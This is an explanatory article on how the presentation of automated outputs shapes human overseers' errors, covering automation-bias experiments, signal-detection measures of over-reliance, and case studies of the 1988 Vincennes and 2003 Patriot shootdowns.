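# How the Presentation of AI Outputs Shapes Errors by Human Overseers

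## Overseers, displays and the errors that can be counted

In human oversight of an automated system, a person, the overseer, has the authority to accept, reject or correct what the system outputs or proposes. Examples of overseers are a radiologist who reads a scan that software has already marked, and a programmer who approves or refuses commands proposed by an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. Many of the systems are decision-support systems, which give a person information, a classification or advice but leave the decision to that person. The EDPS (2025), the authority that supervises data protection in the European Union's own institutions, defines effective oversight as involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes".

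Overseers usually see a label, a score, a mark on an image, a summary or a request for approval rather than the underlying facts. Designers can change any of these without changing whether the output is right. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) sorts the causes of excessive reliance into three groups: the user, the organization, and the technical design, which includes how a system presents information. Its military cases are the Patriot missile system and the Aegis combat system, which were in use during the shootdowns of 2003 and 1988, respectively.

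### From the data to the decision

In a hypothetical case, a bank customer sends £9,000 to a new recipient, a fraud filter rates the payment, and a clerk decides whether to release it. If the recipient's account opened yesterday and the database does not yet show this, the filter bases its rating on outdated records. The filter may also give accurate records the wrong weight.

The software then displays the result of the calculation. Suppose it shows a green "low risk" label for every score below 0.50. A payment that scored 0.48 now looks the same as one that scored 0.02, so the clerk can't see that the first was close to the threshold. With forty payments in the queue, the clerk may look closely only at the red ones. A clerk who does examine a green one can phone the customer or open the account history, but a check helps only if it draws on other evidence. If the history screen uses the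 same stale database as the filter, it will appear to confirm the filter's result even when that result is wrong. Even after a good check, the clerk can still make the wrong decision, for instance by hurrying and pressing "release" because it is the default button.

Presentation cannot repair the stale record. Its influence begins at the label and runs through everything the clerk does afterwards.

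### Names for the errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), described automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A commission error is acting on a wrong automated output, as when a driver who has stopped reading road signs follows a navigation app into a no-entry street. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not point it out. For example, a writer may overlook "form" typed for "from" because the spellchecker did not underline it.

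Commission errors can do great harm when institutions make them. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Officials accepted the system's figures even though it was unlikely that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves.

Complacency means monitoring a usually reliable system too little. A cook whose oven timer has always rung stops glancing through the oven door, and nothing goes wrong until the timer fails. Two other biases also occur without machines. Confirmation bias is seeking or interpreting evidence to fit a belief already held. For example, a gardener who blames the neighbour's dog for a dug-up flowerbed notices paw prints and overlooks the fox hair. Anchoring is judging too close to a value or answer seen first, as when a buyer's offer for a used car stays near an inflated asking price.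 A display can supply the belief that people then seek to confirm, or the first number that anchors their judgment.

### The cockpit and laboratory experiments

Aviation psychologists studied these errors early because airliners were acquiring computers that diagnosed faults and recommended actions. In *Electronic Checklists* (1992), Mosier, Palmer and Degani gave crews in a simulator an engine problem and either a paper or an electronic checklist. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 75% of the crews whose equipment automatically sensed the aircraft's condition shut down an engine, compared with 25% of the crews with paper checklists.

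Later trials put pilots on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the alerting system gave a false message that an engine was on fire. Experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of fire. Aviation Today reported that almost all of them shut the engine down, then stated in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Overseers' statements about their checking are therefore poor evidence of whether they check.

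These flights had no comparison group without an automated aid, so they could not show how many problems pilots would have missed without one. Skitka reports an experiment with such a group in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the research programme. Each of 80 students flew eight short simulated flights, keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

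Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). A missed event was one to which the student did not react at all, since any button press, even a wrong one, counted as noticing. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (65%), and 23% of them followed all six. They still responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall, averaging 88.67 against 83.68 for students without the aid. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how harmful the missed events are, which a count of correct responses does not measure.

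The students guessed that the aid's directives were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so excessive faith in the aid does not explain the result well. Students who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66).

Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Having a second crew member made no difference, and neither did telling students they must verify every directive or adding the word "Verify" to each directive on the screen. The only remedy that helped was explaining omission and commission errors to the students in advance, which cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors.

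Skitka tested whether people who follow a wrong directive fail to look at the gauges or look and discount them. She gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other one failing. The text stated how reliable each source was, and each student made 18 choices as those figures varied. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Students mostly chose the more reliable source, whichever it was. Skitka took this as evidence that commission errors happen because people stop looking for information too soon. The result is suggestive evidence for giving contrary readings equal prominence, but the students had no joystick to operate and no time pressure, so they may have read more carefully than a pilot would.

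### Attention as the common cause

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They argued that complacency and automation bias, previously studied separately, overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring, and it affects experts as well as novices. How much attention overseers give the raw evidence depends on their disposition, their workload and the system's record of reliability.

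Parasuraman and Manzey describe two ways attention can fail. An overseer may never look at the contrary evidence, or may look at it without taking it in. The second failure limits what Skitka's scenario can establish, because a busy person may not process a gauge that is in view. The model also contains a feedback loop. Because the system is usually right, an overseer who skips the check usually suffers no harm and skips it more readily next time, until noticing a failure restores some caution. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's figures fit a slightly milder conclusion, since her best training removed about a third of the commission errors.

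### Rates of over-reliance and under-reliance

Two fractions describe an overseer's record against outputs whose correctness the experimenter knows:

$$\text{over-reliance rate} = \frac{\text{wrong outputs accepted}}{\text{all wrong outputs}}$$

$$\text{under-reliance rate} = \frac{\text{correct outputs rejected}}{\text{all correct outputs}}$$

These definitions match the ones Raees and Papangelis (2026) use in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, their review of 22 experiments. They warn against measuring simple agreement with the AI instead. An overseer who always agrees with a system that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, but will have an over-reliance rate of 100%.

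In some experiments, people give their own answer before seeing the machine's, which allows a narrower count of over-reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks only at cases where the two answers differ, and counts over-reliance when the person switches to a wrong AI answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also requires that the person's first answer was correct. These narrower counts leave out mistakes the person would have made alone, so over-reliance figures from different experiments may not be comparable. Alberdi et al. (2009) caution that the word "over-reliance" can suggest the wrong cause and so the wrong remedy. Here it means only the number of wrong outputs accepted, whatever the reason.

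### Telling right from wrong, and being ready to accept

A change of display can move both rates at once, usually in opposite directions. Signal detection theory, a standard tool for studying how people detect faint or uncertain signals, separates two reasons for such a change. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to oversight. Let *H* be the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects and *F* the share of correct outputs that the overseer rejects. *H* is then one minus the over-reliance rate, and *F* is the under-reliance rate. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve: *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. The two measures are

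$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}.$$

Suppose every output arouses some suspicion in the overseer, and wrong outputs arouse more on average. The sensitivity *d′* is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong outputs and the average for right ones, so an overseer with a *d′* of zero cannot tell them apart. The criterion *c* is the level of suspicion at which the overseer rejects an output, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. An overseer with a higher *c* accepts more readily. Some papers reverse the sign. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for example, treats accepting advice as the positive response, so a negative *c* in that paper indicates a greater readiness to accept.

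In a hypothetical example, overseers review 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are wrong, on display A, and comparable overseers then review the same outputs on display B.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 100) | 60 | 30 |
| Correct outputs rejected (of 900) | 90 | 18 |
| Over-reliance rate | 40% | 70% |
| Under-reliance rate | 10% | 2% |
| Sensitivity *d′* | 1.53 | 1.53 |
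| Criterion *c* | 0.51 | 1.29 |
| Mistaken decisions in total | 130 | 88 |

For display A, *z*(0.60) is 0.25 and *z*(0.10) is −1.28, which gives a *d′* of 1.53 and a *c* of 0.51. Display B made overseers more willing to accept outputs but did not change their ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones. The bottom row shows why accuracy alone is misleading. Overseers make fewer mistakes in total with B because correct outputs are so common, but they accept 30 more wrong outputs.

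Display B adds 30 missed errors but prevents 72 needless rejections, so it is better overall only if a missed error is less than 2.4 times as serious as a needless rejection. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a general rule for finding the best criterion, which multiplies the odds that an output is correct (9 to 1 here) by the ratio of the stakes of handling a correct output to the stakes of handling a wrong one. If missing an error is nine times as serious as a needless rejection, the two factors cancel and the best *c* is zero, which is stricter than the criterion on either display. The paper therefore describes over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes. It also corrects for small samples, where an overseer may catch every error and make *z* infinite, by adding one half to the number caught and one to the number of errors before dividing.

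### The same outputs in different forms

The example supports a conclusion about display B only because both displays showed the same 1,000 outputs. If B had shown subtler errors, *H* would have fallen even if the display itself had no effect. If it had shown fewer errors, overseers might have relaxed because problems were rare. Similarly, a hospital that installs a new model and a new screen on the same day cannot tell which of them changed its doctors' decisions. To isolate the effect of presentation, an experimenter has to know which outputs are wrong, often by planting mistakes among them, and randomly assign comparable overseers to different displays of the same outputs.

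Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, came close to this with 290 people, who judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. All groups got the same puzzles but different forms of help. People who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence before declaring a theme present than people who had no AI. Their *c* was lower by 0.19, or by 0.34 when an explanation came with the recommendation. Overall accuracy and *d′* did not differ significantly between the groups. In a group that could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation, *c* stayed close to that of people without AI. This *c* measures readiness to see a theme, not readiness to accept an AI's answer, but the results resemble the invented example in that accuracy was similar and the mix of mistakes differed.

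*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) controlled the material more tightly, with language models in place of human overseers. Five models judged restaurant recommendations. The experimenters kept the recommendations and customer reviews fixed, but varied the written account of how an assistant had reached its choice and whether each review included the restaurant's name. The models rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations under every version of the account. In the most susceptible model, rejections of correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96% as the account grew more detailed. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a shift in criterion. However, because *H* was already at its ceiling, the formulas cannot cleanly distinguish an overseer that has become more suspicious from one that has become worse at telling right from wrong. An experiment can distinguish the two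 only if it includes some errors that are hard enough for overseers to miss.

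## The Vincennes shootdown: missing altitude and a spoken identification

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was climbing, but the ship's officers, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its radar data and the button presses at most consoles, so investigators could compare what the sensors measured with what the operators had on their screens and what they told their captain.

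The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, and endorsements by General George Crist of U.S. Central Command and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. All three accepted that the aircraft had climbed steadily until the missiles hit it, but they differed over how much the false report of a descent had mattered.

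### What the crew could see

Captain William Rogers commanded from the combat information center, a dark room full of consoles. He and the senior officers faced four flat screens, each 42 inches square. The screens showed ships and aircraft as symbols on a map, with a line for speed and direction, and an operator could attach a label of up to 24 characters to any symbol. They could display an aircraft's course, speed, distance and position relative to an air route, but not its altitude in real time.

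Altitude appeared on a small character readout at the console. When an operator selected, or "hooked", an aircraft, the readout listed its altitude, course, speed, range, identification codes and track number (the computer's label for the aircraft). Officers could see at a glance on a large screen that an aircraft was approaching, but they had to hook it and watch the altitude number change to learn whether it was climbing.

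A separate device displayed the codes that aircraft transponders send in reply to a warship's radio query. Only military aircraft normally reply in Mode II, while civil and military aircraft both use Mode III. The device accepted replies only from a chosen distance, called the range gate. The gate did not follow the hooked aircraft as it moved, so the operator had to move the gate by hand.

The large screen in front of the senior air-warfare officer also showed the airway to Dubai as a single line, although the airway was 20 miles wide. Flight 655 was well inside the airway, about 3.4 miles from its center, but Rogers later listed the distance from the centerline among his reasons for suspicion. He had seen other airliners keep exactly to the line. Showing the airway's two edges would have made it immediately clear that the aircraft was between them.

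### The seven minutes

Vincennes opened fire on the gunboats at 06:43 Greenwich time, four minutes before its radar detected the airliner. The following reconstruction draws on the U.S. Department of Defense timeline and gives distances in nautical miles.

| Time | Distance | Recorded altitude | What the crew entered or said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles | 900 ft | An operator enters the track as "unknown, assumed enemy" |
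| 06:50 | 34 miles | 6,160 ft | The identification supervisor announces a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles | 7,000 ft | A radio warning addresses an "Iranian fighter" at 7,000 ft; an officer calls out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | 20 miles | about 10,000 ft | A radio warning gives the altitude as 10,000 ft; one operator reports a descent on an internal circuit |
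| 06:53 | 15 miles | about 11,000 ft | Reports of a descent begin to reach the captain |
| 06:54:05 | about 12 miles | about 12,400 ft | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles | 13,500 ft | The first missile hits |

The first label was a default, because standing instructions told operators to enter every track from Iran as "unknown, assumed enemy", a category that Crowe called "unidentified assumed hostile". The identification supervisor looked for the flight in a schedule of commercial departures, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late. Cox (2018) writes in *The Fog of War* that the dark room and a time-zone change between Bandar Abbas and Dubai also contributed to the crew's failure to find the flight.

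At about 06:50 the supervisor announced that the aircraft had replied in Mode II with code 1100, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The only reply from the airliner on the tapes is Mode III code 6760, which the airport tower had assigned to it. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had hooked the aircraft as it took off and kept it hooked for almost 90 seconds. During that time the symbol moved out over the water while the range gate stayed near the airport. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have sent the Mode II reply.

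Nobody established which aircraft sent it, and Crowe called the explanation only a possibility. Fogarty also pointed to an Iranian C-130 transport that was transmitting Mode I code 11, which a hurried operator might confuse with Mode II code 1100. But the C-130 took off at about the moment of the missile launch, so it is a better explanation for the sightings that some operators placed just before the missile hit than for the announcement at 06:50.

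The tactical information coordinator did query the aircraft again and received only a Mode III code. This did not rule out a military aircraft, because Iranian military aircraft used Mode III too. Another operator labeled the symbol on the large screen "F-14". The label did not show that it was based on a single reply, which the ship never received again. Several people also believed that the ship's signals-intelligence section had reported an F-14, so the identification appeared to have two sources. Fogarty thought that the section probably had raised the alert, but its operator denied it.

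The label soon affected the radio warnings. The crew addressed an "Iranian fighter" and later an "Iranian F-14" on the military distress frequency, but still an "unidentified" or "unknown" aircraft on the civil frequency. The warnings also gave altitudes, which rose from 4,000 feet to 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. Some of the crew were reporting the climb by radio shortly before others told the captain that the aircraft was descending.

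The officer who called out "possible COMAIR" had noticed the aircraft slowly rising. This officer jumped up and spoke directly to Rogers and the air-warfare officer, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment. The timeline records no change to the label on the screen afterwards. The F-14 identification stayed in view, and people had to remember the correct suggestion because it had only been spoken.

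### From the console to the captain

The range and altitude reports that reached Rogers were correct until about 06:53:45, when the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The information coordinator then began to report over an internal voice circuit that the aircraft was losing altitude. Crist described reports that it was descending 1,000 feet per mile and speeding up. The coordinator feared that officers absorbed in the gunboat fight would forget the aircraft, so the coordinator used every gap in the conversation to remind them, shouting toward the end. The circuit was overloaded because many other stations had joined a channel intended for a few senior positions.

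The aircraft's speed had in fact risen, from 232 knots at 06:48 to about 380. Airliners accelerate as they leave an airport, so this did little to distinguish one from an attacker. Whether the aircraft was climbing or descending was more informative, and the coordinator got that wrong.

The air-warfare officer passed on the report of a descent. A character readout on the console in front of him would have shown that the aircraft was climbing, but he did not check it. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified about the operators. He was also relaying news of the sea battle and the air picture to the task force commander by radio. Fogarty thought this had weakened his ability to judge the aircraft for himself. Captain Rogers had kept his own screen and hook on the gunboats, and he usually left the readouts to operators he considered better trained to use them. He turned the firing key 20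 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

The Vincennes shootdown does not fit the usual picture of automation bias, because the radar measured the altitude correctly and the officers described trusting colleagues in U.S. Department of Defense testimony. The identification signal comes closer to a machine error, but the device may have displayed a genuine reply that the operator assigned to the wrong aircraft. In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, by contrast, the software classified friendly aircraft as threats.

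Fogarty consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the coordinator's reports. Drawing on their advice, he proposed "scenario fulfillment", which means misperceiving data to fit an expected course of events. After a military code was announced, the coordinator was convinced that an F-14 was approaching. An attacking fighter might be expected to descend, so on this explanation the coordinator unconsciously misread a rising altitude as a falling one. This goes further than ordinary confirmation bias because the readout plainly contradicted the belief.

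Scenario fulfillment is an inference about the coordinator's mind. The specialists arrived after the formal hearings had closed, and almost any mistake in the expected direction would fit the term. Other operators' memories are weak support for it. Several recalled an altitude near 7,800 feet, but the airliner was at that height over the sea only twice, while climbing after takeoff and about 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell. Fogarty concluded that the air controllers' supervisor had seen the reading during the fall and misremembered it as coming before the hit. Crowe noted that three others had supported the coordinator's belief in a descent, but he doubted that they had reached it independently.

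Fogarty allowed that the coordinator may have made a simpler mistake, either calling out only distances, which listeners took for altitudes, or swapping the two numbers on the readout. "Eleven, ten, nine" could mean miles of distance or thousands of feet of altitude. Anyone who confused the two would have perceived a descent of exactly 1,000 feet per mile, the rate that Crist described. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. These matches make a swap at least as good an explanation as an unconscious distortion of the altitude, though they do not prove that there was a swap.

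### The changed track number

Cox, writing as director of the Navy's history command, gives another explanation. He says Rogers asked about the aircraft by its old track number and received accurate information about a different plane.

The airliner's track number changed. Vincennes first reported the airliner to nearby ships as track 4474. A minute later the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, reported the same aircraft as 4131. The computer on Vincennes matched the two reports, adopted 4131 and dropped 4474. At 06:51 a British warship, HMS Manchester, used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away over the Gulf of Oman. According to Cox, Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of an American jet returning to its carrier.

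The tapes lend this some support. At 06:52 an operator on Vincennes selected the new 4474 for five seconds, when its speed was 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the target flying at 445 or 450 knots, and the ship's message after the shootdown gave 445. The airliner's recorded speed never exceeded about 385 knots before it was hit.

Other findings count against this explanation. The operator's readout at 06:52 gave track 4474 an altitude of 11,900 feet, and a single figure cannot show a descent. The computer dropped the track 40 seconds later, by about 06:53:45 at the latest, and Rogers was still receiving correct altitudes until then. An operator on another circuit had reported a descent earlier, at around 06:52. The wrong aircraft's data could have prompted that report, but the operator did not mention a track number. The timeline also does not record Rogers asking about 4474.

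Fogarty stated that no track crossover had occurred, because no two aircraft had shared a number on the data link during the period of interest. Someone could still have asked for a number that the computer had since reassigned. The tapes cannot show whether this happened, because they did not record what Rogers and the air-warfare officer did at their consoles. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, used Fogarty's unclassified data to examine swapped track numbers as one possible explanation. The evidence better supports treating the mix-up as a possibility than stating, as Cox does, that it happened.

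Each explanation would require a different fix. If the coordinator misperceived a correct altitude, other people need to see the altitude so they can contradict a false report. If Rogers asked for an outdated number, the system should keep retired numbers out of use for a while and return a warning when someone enters one. If someone confused miles with feet, operators should say the quantity and its unit every time. Showing the altitude trend beside the aircraft's symbol would help in all three cases, because an officer could check the aircraft on the screen without relying on its number or a spoken report.

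### Whether the errors changed the decision

Crowe maintained that Aegis had performed as designed and that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. He also thought it unlikely that either mistake had decided the outcome. Without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Even at 13,000 feet and nine miles away, an aircraft was low enough to attack the ship, so Crowe concluded that a correct altitude report would probably not have been decisive, although he admitted that nobody could be sure.

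This argument has force because much of what worried Rogers was true. The aircraft had left an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, it was heading straight for the ship, and it did not answer repeated warnings. Rogers had less than five minutes to decide, during a gun battle in which one of the ship's guns had jammed and a sharp turn had thrown loose equipment across the room. The timing of the false reports may also support Crowe's case. The coordinator remembered giving them at 11, possibly 10, and nine miles, but according to the recordings the aircraft was between 11 and 12 miles away when Rogers turned the key. If the coordinator's memory is accurate, most of these reports came too late to matter. But Crowe himself placed the first one earlier, at between 15 and 12 miles.

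Still, Rogers had shown that he would respond to contrary evidence. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but held back because the ship had detected no radar emissions from a fighter. A correct report of a climb would have given him another reason to hesitate, though little time to act on it. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent. He also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if Rogers had relied on the Aegis data alone. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

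Crowe also considered the two errors separately. If Fogarty was right about scenario fulfillment, the F-14 identification led the coordinator to report a descent, so preventing the misidentification might have prevented the false report too. If "unidentified assumed hostile" alone was enough to justify firing, that default category deserves as much scrutiny as the F-14 label. Crist evidently saw a problem with the category, since he ordered a correction to the rule that placed every track from Iran in it.

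### The view from USS Sides

The crew of Sides followed the same aircraft and heard Vincennes call it an F-14. Two of them thought it was a regular Iran Air flight and recalled telling their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing this. The captain, Commander David Carlson, considered the aircraft's path, its lack of radar emissions, what an F-14 could do to a ship, and how earlier flights had behaved. He noted its altitude of 11,000 feet, decided it was not a threat, and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane.

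Cox writes that Carlson took the aircraft for an airliner, a stronger claim than the "non-threat" that Fogarty recorded. Carlson did not transmit this judgment because he assumed that the more advanced radar on Vincennes gave its crew better information. His conclusion shows that an officer could hear the F-14 label and still judge that the aircraft was not a threat. But Rogers might not have reached the same conclusion even with better screens, because the aircraft was flying past Sides and directly toward Vincennes, which was also busy with the gunboats.

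Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the task force commander in Bahrain, could not independently check the identification either. His flagship had no working data link, so he relied on Vincennes's spoken report of an F-14. His agreement that the ship could engage if warnings failed gave that identification more authority but added no evidence for it.

The false account of the aircraft's flight persisted after the engagement. Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and had been outside its air corridor. Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasted those statements with Fogarty's findings that it had been climbing and had stayed inside the corridor. Cox also reports that some Navy officers believed Rogers's aggressive handling of the ship had created the danger in which he had to decide, a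 problem that no display could have fixed. Vincennes had entered Iranian waters during the gunboat fight, a fact missing from the first public version of the findings. Crowe later acknowledged that he had been wrong to say the ship was in international waters.

### What the investigators wanted to change

Time's *blaming men not machines* reported, before the findings came out, that the findings held the operators responsible and cleared Aegis. Fogarty's recommendations, however, covered both the equipment and the crew. He asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to find a way to make the range gate follow the hooked aircraft. He also recommended strengthening the position of the ship's own air-defense coordinator, then held by an inexperienced officer, and relieving the senior air-warfare officer of radio duties in similar arrangements.

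Crowe defended Aegis but supported adding an indication of "ascending" or "descending" to the large screen. He also asked for a redesign that would separate crucial information from the rest, arguing that officers should not have to shift their attention between displays to find it. The Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. Nobody was disciplined. The Navy later developed an experimental decision aid for crews in such situations.

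An altitude trend on the large screen would have shown the climb to Rogers and the air-warfare officer, neither of whom had checked the altitude. It would have helped the information coordinator less, because that officer's own readout already showed the altitude rising. The tapes also show that a busy operator may take in little from a screen. In about the final minute, the air-defense coordinator's console repeatedly displayed "SELECT WEAPON", but the coordinator pressed the wrong buttons five times before finding the right one, three seconds after Rogers had turned the key.

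To address this, Crowe wanted a second person, either the senior air-warfare officer or the ship's air-defense coordinator, to confirm any important report, such as a descent, that changed the situation just as the captain was about to fire. On Vincennes, either officer could have checked the reported descent by looking at the readout.

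## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: a machine label and little time to reject it

Unlike the Vincennes shootdown, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 began with an equipment error. Patriot is a U.S. Army air-defense system whose missiles can destroy aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, its computers mislabeled a British Tornado as an enemy missile and, about ten days later, an American F/A-18 as a different type of enemy missile. The two shootdowns killed three airmen.

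### From a radar track to a launch

Two soldiers in a Patriot battery's crew sit side by side at screens in a compartment on a truck. According to *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), one of them, the tactical control officer, identifies objects and decides whether to engage them. The other helps with identification and fires the missile. A battalion command center coordinates several batteries.

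The radar builds a track, a record of an object's movement. The computer compares the track with stored criteria for different threats, such as the typical flight path of a missile. The battery also sends a radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The classification then appears on the screen as a symbol. Bertuccelli describes a display that shows friendly objects in green, unknown ones in amber and hostile ones in red, along with defended areas, terrain and predicted intercept points. The crew can select a symbol to see more data about the object.

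What happens next depends on the engagement mode. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), Patriot will not fire in semi-automatic mode unless an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it will fire unless an operator stops it. Identification has its own setting, which a U.S. Army Patriot manual (2016) lists as automatic or manual.

Suppose a crew has ten seconds to judge a doubtful track but takes twelve. A system that needs the crew's consent to fire will not have launched a missile, but one that fires unless the crew vetoes it will have, and the crew can at most try to abort the missile. Under a veto, hesitating has the same effect as accepting a wrong label, because accepting it takes no action. But requiring consent is no safeguard if the operator gives it by reflex.

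Patriot's designers took the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s intended to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft would have been in the way. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. It reversed this guidance in the 1991 Gulf War because engagements with ballistic missiles were too fast and complicated for people to control each step. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, thinks apparent success in that war made the Army complacent about the mode's weaknesses.

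### The Tornado and the anti-radiation missile

Late on 22 March 2003, Greenwich time, Tornado ZG710 was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The pilot had just begun to descend when a Patriot battery watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles detected the aircraft. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defense, as its rules allowed, and the missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet. The fullest public account of the shootdown is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes a Royal Air Force board of inquiry.

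The computer's criteria for this label were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought the Army should have based them on the weapons Iraq was known to have. A descending Tornado met the broad criteria, so the symbol gave the crew a specific identification based on a loose rule.

The missing IFF reply was one of the criteria for the label, so a crew that treated it as confirmation would have counted the same evidence twice. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could query aircraft in Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used.

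Other units would have been the crew's best independent source of information about the airspace. This battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery. The board thought more information about the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognize a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

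Accounts conflict on how much time the crew had. The Ministry of Defence says they had about one minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says less than 10 seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, such as the time from the first symbol and the time left once the computer had worked out an engagement, but neither source explains its figure. The difference matters for any remedy, because a crew can make a radio call in a minute but can do little more than glance at a second reading in ten seconds. The board believed waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed.

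American investigators put more emphasis on the aircraft than the British board did. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), U.S. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed IFF and found that the Patriot crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed those rules among the causes.

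### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two or three days after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one. The pilot believed that the battery's radar had targeted the plane, so the pilot fired a missile at the radar, damaging it but hurting nobody, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The incident shows that a warning of radar contact can mislead a pilot who doesn't know whose radar it is.

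After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. A battery could then fire only after someone returned a launcher to ready status. In effect, ordering a launcher to ready status now meant consenting to fire, though the order didn't sound like consent.

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were returning to their carrier from the Karbala area. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts the events using Central Command's summary. One Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to the command center, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also reported a missile and concluded that it was being targeted. Because the reports agreed, the operators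 became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

The tactical director at the command center then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes that the director meant only to prepare the launchers, and that he or she either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Two interceptors launched. NBC News reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the F/A-18s, saw the flashes and tried to evade the missiles, but they reached his aircraft in less than ten seconds and killed him.

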